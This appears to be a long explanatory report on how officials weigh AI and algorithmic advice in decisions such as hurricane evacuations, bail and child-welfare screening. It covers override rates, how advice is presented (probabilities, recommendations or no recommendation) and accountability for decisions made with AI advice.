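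The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is significant only on a test that looks for an effect in one direction. The difference was much larger when the score came from consultants (12.9% against 6.2%) than from an algorithm (11.6% against 10.6%), though chance could explain that contrast.

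The civil servants did the opposite, following the score in 5.0% of cases when the name was Moroccan and in 8.3% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the main reason was a scandal that had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in applications for childcare benefits. Its staff then checked the flagged applications and wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with dual nationality. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

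The scandal probably explains much of their distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a gap that could be due to chance. Their greater leniency towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher is harder to explain. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, or they may have given the answer that looked fair because the survey came from a panel with links to the government. Professional training could also explain it, but other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Nobody gave civil servants the same task before the scandal, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

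Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well. An emergency manager who saw an AI model correctly predict Hurricane Isaias's track may be more willing to follow the model next time, even on wind strength, which it has predicted less accurately.

Officials may also follow disaster warnings selectively. They might accept a flood warning for a neighbourhood known for flooding but doubt the same warning for one that has never flooded. Past floods are real evidence, but if the model already accounts for them, the official is counting them twice.

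### Do judges improve on the algorithm?

Overriding advice helps only if the official's own decision is better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended jail for those who scored 6. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations.

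A judge might override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people, which is a different threshold rather than a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to test how well each distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The better decision-maker is the one whose released defendants less often miss a hearing or get arrested again.

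Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show roughly how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% (margin of error roughly 40% to 97%) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Judges' decisions raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed a hearing or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody. If that estimate is right, the people judges jailed were on average less risky than the people they released.

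The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage probably came from information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. They then jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

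Judges may have had aims that the study didn't measure, but the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Child-welfare workers and the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that officials could spot many of an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for the child. If the score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. A software fault caused some wrong scores, and the researchers could later calculate the correct ones.

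Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These suspicions were often justified. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

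De-Arteaga and colleagues used the corrected score as their standard, so they showed that workers could often tell when the algorithm had received bad data. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could do better than an algorithm that was working properly. That is much harder, so an official who can spot bad data could still fail to outperform a working algorithm.

The hotline workers were also better able than the judges to find errors. They heard the call and had access to the correct records and time to check them. They had made these decisions without a score before 2016. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes.

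De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the score came into use would do as well as those hired before. Similarly, an emergency manager who has only planned evacuations with an AI system might be slow to notice that the system had received yesterday's river levels.

### "There is danger" and "there is none"

The hotline workers corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. They may have thought that overlooking a child in danger was worse than making an unnecessary visit. Officials who think this way will accept a warning more readily than reassurance, and they may be right to do so.

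Suppose a mayor thinks a hurricane has a 50% chance of striking, and an AI's advice is right 80% of the time, whether or not the hurricane strikes. If the AI recommends evacuating, the mayor should raise the estimate to 80%. If it recommends staying put, the mayor should lower the estimate to 20%, but that is still above the invented county's 10% threshold for evacuating, so the mayor should override the advice and evacuate. If the mayor's initial estimate had been 15%, the same recommendation would have lowered it to about 4%, and the mayor should have followed the advice.

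Overriding advice to stay put because a miss is worse than a false alarm makes sense if the AI reports only which outcome it estimates is more likely. It can be a mistake if the advice already accounts for the costs of both errors. Suppose the AI recommends staying put only when the chance of a strike is below 10%. A mayor who evacuates at 6% for this reason is counting the cost of a miss twice, which costs the county $0.8 million on average.

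Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, simulated how an AI could adapt to a decision-maker who accepts one kind of advice more readily than another. They used real data on patients with suspected heart disease, but the doctor was simulated. In their example, a missed diagnosis was three times as bad as a false one. They assumed that this would make the doctor 1.5 times as likely as usual to accept advice that a patient had the disease, and half as likely to accept advice that a patient didn't. Because these figures were assumed, they are not evidence of how real doctors behave.

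One study compared an ordinary AI adviser with one that had learned the doctor's weaknesses and habits and gave no advice when it was unlikely to help. Among younger patients with the disease, the adapted adviser led the doctor to correct 71% of missed diagnoses, against 49% for the ordinary one. Because both advisers caused many false diagnoses, total errors rose by 18% with the adapted adviser and 41% with the ordinary one, so an agency that counted only errors would have rejected both. The adapted adviser still reduced total harm substantially because it prevented the more serious errors, while the ordinary one made almost no difference to harm.

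Evidence from real courts is mixed on whether officials tend to accept warnings. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues departed from the algorithm's advice about equally often in both directions. For every 100 defendants, they jailed about ten against its advice and released eight or nine against its advice. Their override rates, 54% for recommendations to jail and 12% for recommendations to release, make them look much more inclined towards leniency because the algorithm recommended release for about 84 defendants in every 100. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient but discount those that were too harsh.

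If officials resist AI advice to act more than advice not to act, or the reverse, the direction probably depends on which error they fear more. A mayor can be criticized both for ordering a needless evacuation and for failing to order one before a hurricane, and the hotline study can't show which kind of advice a mayor would resist.

### What the official knows and the model doesn't

Officials have the strongest case for overriding an AI when they know a relevant fact that it lacks. Suppose the invented county's only bridge to the mainland closes, so half the residents can't leave before the storm. The forecast gives a 12% chance of a strike, and an AI that assumes the bridge is open recommends evacuating. Evacuating would cost the same but avert only half the loss, so the chance of a strike needed to justify it rises from 10% to 20%. Because 12% is below the new threshold, the mayor should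 override the AI, even if its storm forecast is accurate.

If the mayor had learned of the closure three days earlier, the same fact might have justified evacuating sooner, because everyone would have needed more time to get out. Other local facts change how much harm each error would do. A festival that has filled the campsites makes a missed evacuation more harmful, and a hospital whose patients can't travel safely makes an evacuation order more harmful. An official can test a reason for overriding by asking whether it changes the chance of the danger, the harm and expense of acting, or the harm that acting would prevent. A disaster in another state last month is usually a poor reason to override because it changes none of these.

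Officials may also know that local conditions have changed since developers trained the model. Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, showed 11 officials from three Pennsylvania health departments a prototype that mapped the risk of fatal drug overdoses. Its model was trained on the prescription records of more than 5 million patients. The officials were interested in using it to decide where to send help and to argue for their priorities with other organisations, but they doubted that it would keep up with the epidemic in their own areas. Their concern was reasonable, because a growing share of deaths involves illegal fentanyl, which prescription records don't capture well. The study used focus groups, so it doesn't show whether the officials would have followed or overridden the tool in a real decision.

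In a laboratory experiment reported in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), participants guessed the colour of a hidden pot over several rounds, using recommendations from an adviser who had seen some evidence but might be biased. Participants who also received some evidence of their own were better at rejecting incorrect recommendations, but they did not guess correctly more often overall.

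An official will use such knowledge only if overriding the AI isn't too great a personal risk. If the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe is large enough, a mayor may follow the AI despite knowing that the bridge is closed.

### Checking advice against the clock

Finding an AI's mistakes takes time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on automated advice. Both are common in evacuations. An emergency manager with 36 hours until landfall and a clearance time of 30 hours has six hours to question a forecast, consult the neighbouring counties and decide.

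Wolczynski and colleagues count the time that experts spend resolving disagreements with an AI against the benefit of its advice. In one simulation, they assume that it is worth resolving ten disagreements to improve one decision. The county can do a similar calculation. Correcting a wrong recommendation to stay put when the true risk is 20% saves $2 million on average. If one check in ten finds such an error, a check is worth at most $0.2 million, and it does more harm than good if the delay to the evacuation costs more than that. An agency can make checks quicker by preparing before the season, for example by listing the roads and shelters that the model assumes are open.

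An AI may also discourage an official from admitting that the evidence isn't good enough yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people were less willing to withhold judgement when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers made them more likely to override the advice and improved their accuracy, but they still withheld judgement less often than people without AI. High stakes may therefore make officials more critical of AI advice but still leave them less willing to wait for more evidence than they would be without it. In an outbreak like Hamburg's in 2011, they might name a food as the source too soon.

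Most warnings are updated several times, and people may distrust an update for poor reasons. Kamijo and colleagues found that participants followed advice only about 75% of the time, even when they had no other information and should always have followed it. They followed it less after the adviser changed a recommendation, and also after the adviser repeated the same one many times. Both effects were weaker when the adviser was a computer program, which participants followed more often than a human. A change in a hurricane forecast usually reflects better information, so a mayor who loses confidence in the forecast whenever it changes may override it as it becomes more accurate.

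Hurricane forecasters provide some evidence from real emergencies. In 2025, the official forecasts did better relative to DeepMind's on wind than on position, so the forecasters' judgement seems to have helped more with wind. But forecasters sometimes depart from DeepMind's forecast without thinking it is wrong, because they also blend several models and avoid sudden changes in the track.

There is less evidence about the local officials who act on these forecasts. The Alabama emergency manager who published a chatbot's mistaken wind map as Isaias approached relied on AI too much, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

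### What an override rate can show

An agency might want to measure human oversight by counting how often officials override the AI. This number mixes two things that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates, a person's general tendency to accept advice and their ability to tell good advice from bad. If a decision has two options, the share that an official gets right with an AI's help is

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − f) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × h

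Here p_H is how often the official would be right alone, and p_AI is how often the AI is right. When the two disagree, the official accepts a share h of the AI's right advice and a share f of its wrong advice. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers cases where the official correctly rejects the AI's advice, and the third covers cases where the official correctly accepts it.

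Suppose the official alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 decisions, both are right in 56 and both are wrong in 6. Only the official is right in 14, and only the AI is right in 24. The table shows three officials who each override the AI 19 times.

| Official | Overrides when the AI is wrong (of 14) | Overrides when the AI is right (of 24) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
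|---|---|---|---|
| Good at spotting errors | 14 | 5 | 89 |
| Can't tell good advice from bad | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| Overrides only good advice | 0 | 19 | 61 |

An official who never overrode the AI would get 80 right, more than the second and third officials but fewer than the first. So neither a high nor a low override rate shows that oversight is working. The rate also leaves out the six cases where the official and the AI make the same mistake. If a law requires human oversight, an agency can't prove it has complied just by reporting that staff override 19% of recommendations.

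In a field study of judges, Angelova and colleagues found that a judge's override rate didn't predict whether the judge would do better than the algorithm. They also cite a study of hiring in which the managers who most often overrode a recommendation system made worse hires.

A better test would use cases where the agency knows the advice is wrong. The software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers such cases by accident. Before the hurricane season, a county could give its emergency managers 20 practice storms with AI recommendations, five of them based on a planted error such as an unrecorded road closure or an out-of-date forecast. The managers would write down their own decision before seeing the AI's, so the county could see when the advice changed their minds. It would then count how many of the five bad recommendations they rejected and how many of the fifteen good ones they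 accepted. Five errors would measure each manager's ability only roughly, but a mayor who orders one evacuation per term would take decades to provide as much evidence.

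## Should the AI give a probability, a recommendation or neither?

If an AI's evacuation advice lists the roads it treated as open, an emergency manager can notice if one of them is actually closed. The manager can't make this check if the advice is just "evacuate". An agency buying an AI system therefore has to choose the form of its advice as well as the model.

### Four ways to advise on one storm

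Suppose an AI puts the chance of a strike on the invented county at 12%. Its supplier could present that result in four ways.

| Form of advice | What the mayor reads | What it hides | What it leaves to the mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no forecast | "The hurricane will probably miss the county." | The 12% | The whole decision, with little to base it on |
| Probability | "There is a 12% chance of a strike." | Nothing about the danger, but it ignores costs | Weighing a miss against a false alarm, and working out the threshold |
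| Probability with thresholds | "12%. Evacuate from 20% if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, from 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and from 5% if it is 19 times as bad." | Very little | Choosing the cost ratio |
| Recommendation | "Evacuate." | The 12% and the cost ratio | Whether to follow it |

The yes-or-no forecast suits this county worst because it changes from "miss" to "strike" at a 50% chance, while the county should evacuate at 10% or above. At a 40% chance, the forecast would still be "miss", and a mayor who relied on it would not evacuate. That would cost the county $8 million on average, compared with $2 million for evacuating.

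A recommendation avoids this problem if the AI uses the county's cost ratio, but the mayor can't tell from "evacuate" whether the probability is 12% or 90%. If the bridge closes and the threshold rises to 20%, the mayor should override the advice at 12% and follow it at 90%.

With a probability, the mayor can make that adjustment but has to do the arithmetic. The third form includes the arithmetic, and a supplier could shorten it to one number. At a probability of 12%, evacuating is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 7.3 times (0.88/0.12) as bad as a false alarm. The mayor then only has to defend the view that the ratio is above about 7.3, rather than exactly 9.

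### How people react to a bare verdict

Yes-or-no forecasts also change people's beliefs. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's forecast, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's forecast.

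People whose estimates already leaned toward the AI's forecast hardly changed them. After "Under 21", those who had given a probability below about 31% left it unchanged on average. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of, although the arithmetic suggests the reverse. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a forecast of "strike" should raise a 5% estimate to about 17% and a 30% estimate to about 63%. The half of the participants who learned how accurate the AI was showed the same pattern.

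Judging ages is very different from judging storms. But two days before a possible landfall, most mayors probably put the chance of a strike below 31%. If they react like these participants, an AI telling them "the hurricane will probably miss" won't change their estimate, whether the AI puts the chance of a strike at 1% or 40%.

### What a probability adds

Three similar experiments preceded the road-salting experiment described earlier, in which advice worked better with a probability attached. LeClerc (2014) describes them in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn. In these three, salting cost $1,000 and an icy night without salt cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

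In the largest of the three, every student saw a temperature forecast, and some also saw a recommendation or the chance of freezing. The table covers the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Its first column of figures shows how much more their decisions cost on average than the best possible decisions, leaving out the effect of luck.

| Shown with the temperature forecast | Extra cost per night | Didn't salt when the chance was 17–23% | Salted when the chance was 10–16% |
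|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 51% | 30% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 51% | 22% |
| Percentage ("20% chance") | $223 | 65% | 10% |
| Frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $205 | 54% | 21% |

Giving the percentage reduced the extra cost by about a third. The recommendation's smaller improvement could have been due to chance. The benefit disappeared among the other 134 students, who began with much less accurate forecasts and apparently never regained trust in them.

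The third column matters most for an evacuation. When the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw it as a percentage salted less often than students who saw no probability. They seem to have thought 20% was low. Of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two reported comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who reported a percentage threshold for salting put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the right figure. A mayor who makes the same mistake will not order an evacuation at 12%.

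The payment scheme probably exaggerated this. Students earned a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above what they would have had by salting every night, so always salting earned nothing and a failed gamble couldn't earn less. Every group in the table would have had a lower average cost if it had ignored the forecasts and always salted. Mayors have much more to lose from a failed gamble.

LeClerc then tried to improve the recommendation by explaining it. Some students read how the 17% threshold followed from the two costs, and others read that following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation reduced the average cost. Students given a plain recommendation made fewer mistakes near the threshold than those given only a forecast (35% against 41%), but adding an explanation made little further difference.

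But the students who learned the threshold never saw each night's chance of freezing, so they could not apply the threshold themselves. In the last of the three experiments, students saw the chance and a recommendation, but not the threshold behind it. Their decisions cost $1,034 a night on average, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the forecast. When the chance was just above the threshold, the students who saw the recommendation still failed to salt 60% of the time. None of these experiments tested the third form of advice, a probability shown next to its threshold.

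### How far the result extends

*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies from weather, medicine and other fields. Nearly all the studies that compared a probability with a single prediction found that people given the probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), adds that these benefits depend on forecasters presenting the probability well.

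The review grades the quality of the studies but doesn't average their effect sizes, so the reduction of about a third remains one laboratory's estimate. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Joslyn is an author of at least 8 of the 15 papers that Ripberger and colleagues cite for the main finding. Mark Roulston, who also wrote about the boy who cried wolf, is an author of two more.

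One of those two is a laboratory experiment by Roulston and Kaplan (2009) on how people understand uncertainty in temperature forecasts. Undergraduates saw a five-day forecast, chose which of two statements about the temperature was more likely to come true, and won a little money if it did. Students who also saw ranges around the expected temperature chose correctly more often, whatever subject they studied. A similar experiment, *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts*, presented the uncertainty in a table or a bar graph. Both formats helped on average, but in some cases the extra information led to worse choices.

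These two experiments show that people can read a forecast's uncertainty, but not that they can act on it when one error is much worse than the other. The students only had to say which outcome was more likely, and when a hurricane has a 12% chance of hitting, that outcome is a miss.

### Words, percentages and ranges

Forecasters often use words such as "likely" or "possible" instead of numbers. Ripberger and colleagues found strong evidence for putting a number next to the word, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance)". If "unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 33%, it describes both a storm the county should ignore and one it should evacuate for.

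People also read the same phrase differently for different dangers. Ripberger and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" to mean 1% to 5% for showers but 10% to 15% for a hurricane. In the invented county, those two readings lead to opposite decisions. Words are also easier than numbers to interpret in a way that suits the reader, so a mayor who doesn't want to evacuate in the tourist season can discount "possible" more easily than 12%.

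Whether the number is a percentage or a frequency seems to matter less. Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either, but they recommend percentages because frequencies sometimes confuse people. LeClerc's two groups made about equally good decisions. The form of a frequency also affects how large the risk seems. In one study, pregnant women saw more risk in a "1 in X" figure than in the same risk written with larger numbers.

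An AI that gives a probability should state exactly what event it refers to. Many people misread "a 30% chance of rain" because they aren't sure whether it means 30% of the area, 30% of the time or 30% of similar days. Berg (2022), in *Communicating Probabilities and Risk*, a talk at a hurricane workshop, warned forecasters to distinguish the chance at one point from the chance anywhere in an area. There might be a 12% chance of hurricane-force winds somewhere in the county but only a 7% chance at the town hall. The county's $20 million loss has to refer to the same event as the probability, or comparing the probability with the 10% threshold is meaningless.

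A range shows how well the forecaster knows the probability. Ripberger and colleagues recommend giving a range when a single figure would look too precise. *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, a review of research on climate communication, found that people understood ranges better when the ranges came with a lower and an upper number. It also found that people understood uncertainty better when they read the reason for it.

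A range that includes the threshold for evacuating can leave an official unable to decide. Suppose the AI gives a mayor a range of 8% to 16% for the chance of a strike. If 8% and 16% are equally plausible, evacuating is right on average, because the expected loss from staying put depends on the average, 12%, which is above the threshold. The mayor can judge from the width of the range how much a further check could change the answer. A mayor who has time should find out more, and otherwise should act on the 12%.

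### When the AI reports how sure it is

Some systems display a confidence level for an answer, which is different from how likely the danger is. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice. They rated their confidence in their own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, at about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made less difference (about 5.8 against 5.7). Explaining the advice or the AI's uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

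An AI can also show doubt by hedging, with a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. They became warier of the AI's good answers as well as its bad ones. Even a well-founded confidence figure may not help. In another experiment the paper cites, people struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about, so knowing when to rely on their own judgement didn't improve their decisions.

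When hurricane models predict different tracks, a mayor usually has no better idea than the AI of where the storm will go. But the mayor may know more about local bridges, campsites and hospitals, so a note that lists what the AI doesn't know about the county should be more useful than one that reports "confidence: low".

### The third answer: "no recommendation"

If an official expects a penalty for wrongly overriding an AI, the AI's recommendation distorts the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the AI sometimes give a neutral answer, in effect "don't know". In the county example with a penalty of 10, the mayor's threshold for evacuating is 7% after "evacuate", 40% after "stay put" and the correct 10% after no recommendation.

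Suppose the AI puts the chance of the $20 million loss at 8%, but the emergency manager knows the sea wall is damaged, which raises the chance to 25%. If the AI recommends staying put, the mayor follows the recommendation, which costs the county $3 million more on average than evacuating. If the AI gives no recommendation for storms this close to the threshold, the mayor evacuates.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that an AI that can also give a neutral answer can always be set up so that the official using it does at least as well as either would alone. The proof assumes that officials expect no penalty for errors they make after a neutral answer.

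They also show that, under certain conditions, an AI should give a recommendation less often if officials are too reluctant to override it. In this county, that applies to "stay put", which distorts the mayor's decision far more than "evacuate" does. A designer might therefore let the AI recommend "evacuate" when the probability is at least 15%, but "stay put" only when it is below 3%.

If an AI can only recommend one action or the other, adding a neutral answer gives the official more information, because there are now three possible messages instead of two. But replacing a probability with a neutral answer removes information. Suppose the AI withholds its estimate whenever it is between 4% and 20%, and that half the storms in that range have a 5% chance of striking and half have a 19% chance. The mayor knows only that the average is 12%, so the county evacuates every time and spends $2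 million per storm. If the mayor could see the estimates, the county would stay put at 5% and evacuate at 19%, and the average cost would fall to $1.5 million.

Withholding a number can still make sense, because a number can act as a recommendation. If everybody knows that the county evacuates when the probability reaches 10%, publishing 8% amounts to advising against evacuation, and the mayor might fear a penalty for ignoring that advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, hiding a narrow band of estimates around the threshold can do more good than harm when there is such a penalty, but would only do harm without one.

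The designer also has to decide when the AI should stay silent. The AI's uncertainty isn't reason enough, because the official may be just as unsure. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can't in general show which cases the human would judge better. Identifying those cases requires records of what the human and the AI each predicted and what then happened.

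In an online experiment reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), each person made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with one of several recommendation systems, assigned at random. The best system assumed that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure, and concentrated on being useful in those cases. People using it did better than people working alone and better than the best algorithm working alone. This is unusual, since in a review of 53 articles that the paper cites, the human with an algorithm did best in only 16.

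To build such a system, a designer must learn where people go wrong without it. A beach authority could collect hundreds of decisions its managers made without the system, or withhold recommendations on randomly chosen days. A county that orders one evacuation in a decade makes too few decisions to do either.

Withholding a recommendation on an evacuation favours staying, because people remain where they are unless someone orders them to leave. The mayor may also take the silence as reassurance. An AI that withholds a recommendation should therefore give its reason and the time by which the mayor must decide. The mayor's next step depends on the reason, since an estimate close to the threshold requires judgement, while missing storm-surge data requires a telephone call to get it.

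### Should an official get an instruction or a number?

In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers asked a meeting of atmospheric scientists for "less data and more decision-level information", LeClerc reports. An official with six hours to decide has little time to interpret a forecast. Many officials have no training in probability, and the students' road-salting decisions suggest that few people work out a threshold for themselves. One duty officer might act at 10% and another in the same county at 30%. A recommendation that applies one threshold to every storm removes that inconsistency.

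Those who prefer probabilities can reply that comparing a 12% forecast with a printed 10% threshold takes no longer than reading "evacuate". Different thresholds are also often legitimate, since the coast should evacuate at a lower probability than the inland area. And people may not follow recommendations. LeClerc's students followed their recommendations for three nights on average before abandoning them, probably because nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. A 10% threshold can produce an even higher share of false alarms.

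But the students' behaviour is weak evidence about mayors, because nobody penalised the students for overriding the advice and they saw the result every night. Kentucky's judges, who had reasons to fear blame, did change their decisions when the law recommended release. Officials who fear blame may follow a recommendation too readily, which is another reason to give a probability instead.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model strongly favours giving only the probability. If an official can already see it, a recommendation adds no information and only distorts the decision. But their official reads the probability correctly and, apart from the penalty, applies the public's threshold. LeClerc's students did neither, and they did best with both a probability and some form of guidance. The disagreement is therefore about whether it is worse to react too little to a small probability or to defer too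 much to a recommendation.

In the invented county, the answer depends on what the AI recommends. Suppose a mayor who sees only the probability acts at 18% instead of 10%, roughly the students' mistake. This mayor would stay put at a 15% chance, which costs the county $1 million more on average than evacuating. If the AI adds "evacuate", the penalty lowers the mayor's threshold to 7%. At worst, the mayor then orders an evacuation at just above 7%, which wastes about $0.6 million. "Evacuate" therefore does more good than harm here, while "stay put" raises the threshold to 40% and makes the students' mistake worse. These figures support always showing the probability and the county's threshold, adding "evacuate" when the probability exceeds the threshold, and rarely adding "stay put". A county that cares less about misses could reach a different answer.

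A recommendation assumes that the AI has the county's cost ratio, and a small language model may not notice if it is missing. Recommendations are easier to defend for frequent decisions such as closing a beach, because the agency can set one threshold, check it against a season's results and correct it. Lifeguards then don't need to see a probability every morning.

### A sample advice note

The note below is for the invented county at 06:00 on a Tuesday, with new forecasts due at 11:00 and 17:00. The last column shows how much evidence supports including each line.

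| Line | Text of the note | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "12% chance of hurricane-force winds somewhere in the county by Friday morning. Of 100 storms with a forecast like this, about 12 would bring them." | Good: many experiments, mostly with students and the public |
| Range | "8% to 16%. The models disagree about when the storm will turn north." | Some, for understanding; none for evacuation decisions |
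| Missing data | "No aircraft measurements since midnight. Nobody has confirmed that the bridge is open." | None found |
| Cost ratio | "A miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so evacuate from 10%. The county commissioners set this ratio in May." | Indirect: explaining a threshold didn't help students who couldn't see the probability |
| Latest hour to decide | "Tuesday 18:00. Clearing the roads takes 30 hours, and they become unsafe at midnight on Wednesday night." | No experiment; it follows from the clearance time |
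| What would change the advice | "A forecast below 10%. If the bridge closes, the threshold rises to 20% and the deadline moves earlier." | No experiment; it follows from the threshold formula |
| Recommended action | "Get buses and shelters ready. If the 17:00 forecast is still 10% or more, order the evacuation." | Some: students decided better with advice and a probability than with advice alone |

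The chance of a strike is already above the threshold, but the note doesn't recommend evacuating at 06:00 because an order at 17:00 would cost the same and protect as many people. The county can therefore wait for two more forecasts. A system limited to "evacuate" and "stay put" couldn't tell the county this.

Ordinary software should fill in the line on missing data by checking which sources have arrived. A language model can't do this reliably. Fadurudeen instructed a weather assistant to say that it couldn't access live alerts, and it usually didn't. The emergency manager should add local facts, such as the state of the bridge. Bittle reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon. A chatbot can make the note easier to read, but it can also introduce mistakes, so a person should check the wording.

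The note treats the county as one zone. With separate costs for each area, the thresholds would be about 4% for the coast and 19% for the inland area, so at 12% the note would recommend preparing to evacuate only the coast.

For a recall, the AI would estimate how many more people will fall ill for each day of waiting, instead of giving the latest hour to decide. The probability would have to refer to the suspected food, not to the outbreak. In Hamburg in May 2011, the line on missing data would have read "The laboratory has not yet compared the bacteria on the cucumbers with those from the patients", and the line on what would change the advice, "A different strain".

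## Who is answerable for a decision made with AI advice?

In the sample advice note for the invented county, a supplier's model estimated the 12% chance of a strike, the county commissioners chose the cost ratio of 9, an emergency manager checked the bridge, and the mayor would sign the order. If the evacuation went badly, an inquiry that asked only whether the mayor had followed the AI would learn little about who had made the mistake.

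*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) studies how organisations assign responsibility when they adopt algorithms. It notes that a manager can delegate a task to staff, but usually not the duty to answer for it. It also warns of a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for part of what the system does. An agency can avoid this by assigning each task before an emergency.

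### Four tasks that need an owner

| Task | Who should answer for it | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the probability | The forecasting agency or the AI's supplier | Calibration over many forecasts, and whether the data were current |
| Setting the cost ratio | An elected body, in public, before the season | Whether it published the ratio and its reasons |
| Choosing the action | The official with the legal power to give the order | Whether the decision fitted what the official knew at the time |
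| Buying and maintaining the system | The head of the agency that uses it | Tests before purchase, updates, data feeds and staff training |

Forecasters should answer for the probability because they make enough forecasts for their errors to show. A mayor can't check the number and may want a low one in the tourist season. The county should decide in advance whose probability counts. Otherwise, if one model gives a 14% chance and the official forecast gives 8%, a mayor with a 10% threshold could justify either decision by picking a forecast.

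How much worse it is to miss a necessary evacuation than to order a needless one is partly a question of fact. Engineers and economists can estimate how many people a flood would kill and how much pay residents would lose in an evacuation. But they have no special authority to decide how many needless evacuations are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Both errors harm residents, so officials they can vote out should make that choice.

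Commissioners have good reason to avoid publishing a ratio, because it implicitly puts a value on lives and their opponents will quote it after the next death. A state could make publishing one easier by issuing a default that each county must adopt or replace. Commissioners who set a ratio in May can't anticipate a September festival that fills the campsites, so the mayor needs the power to depart from it and give a reason. Setting the ratio in advance is still better than letting the mayor choose it during the storm, when fear of blame is strongest.

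The mayor remains answerable for the order even after following the AI's advice. "The chance was 12% and the commissioners' threshold was 10%" is a reason that somebody else can check, whereas "The AI told me to" does not explain the decision.

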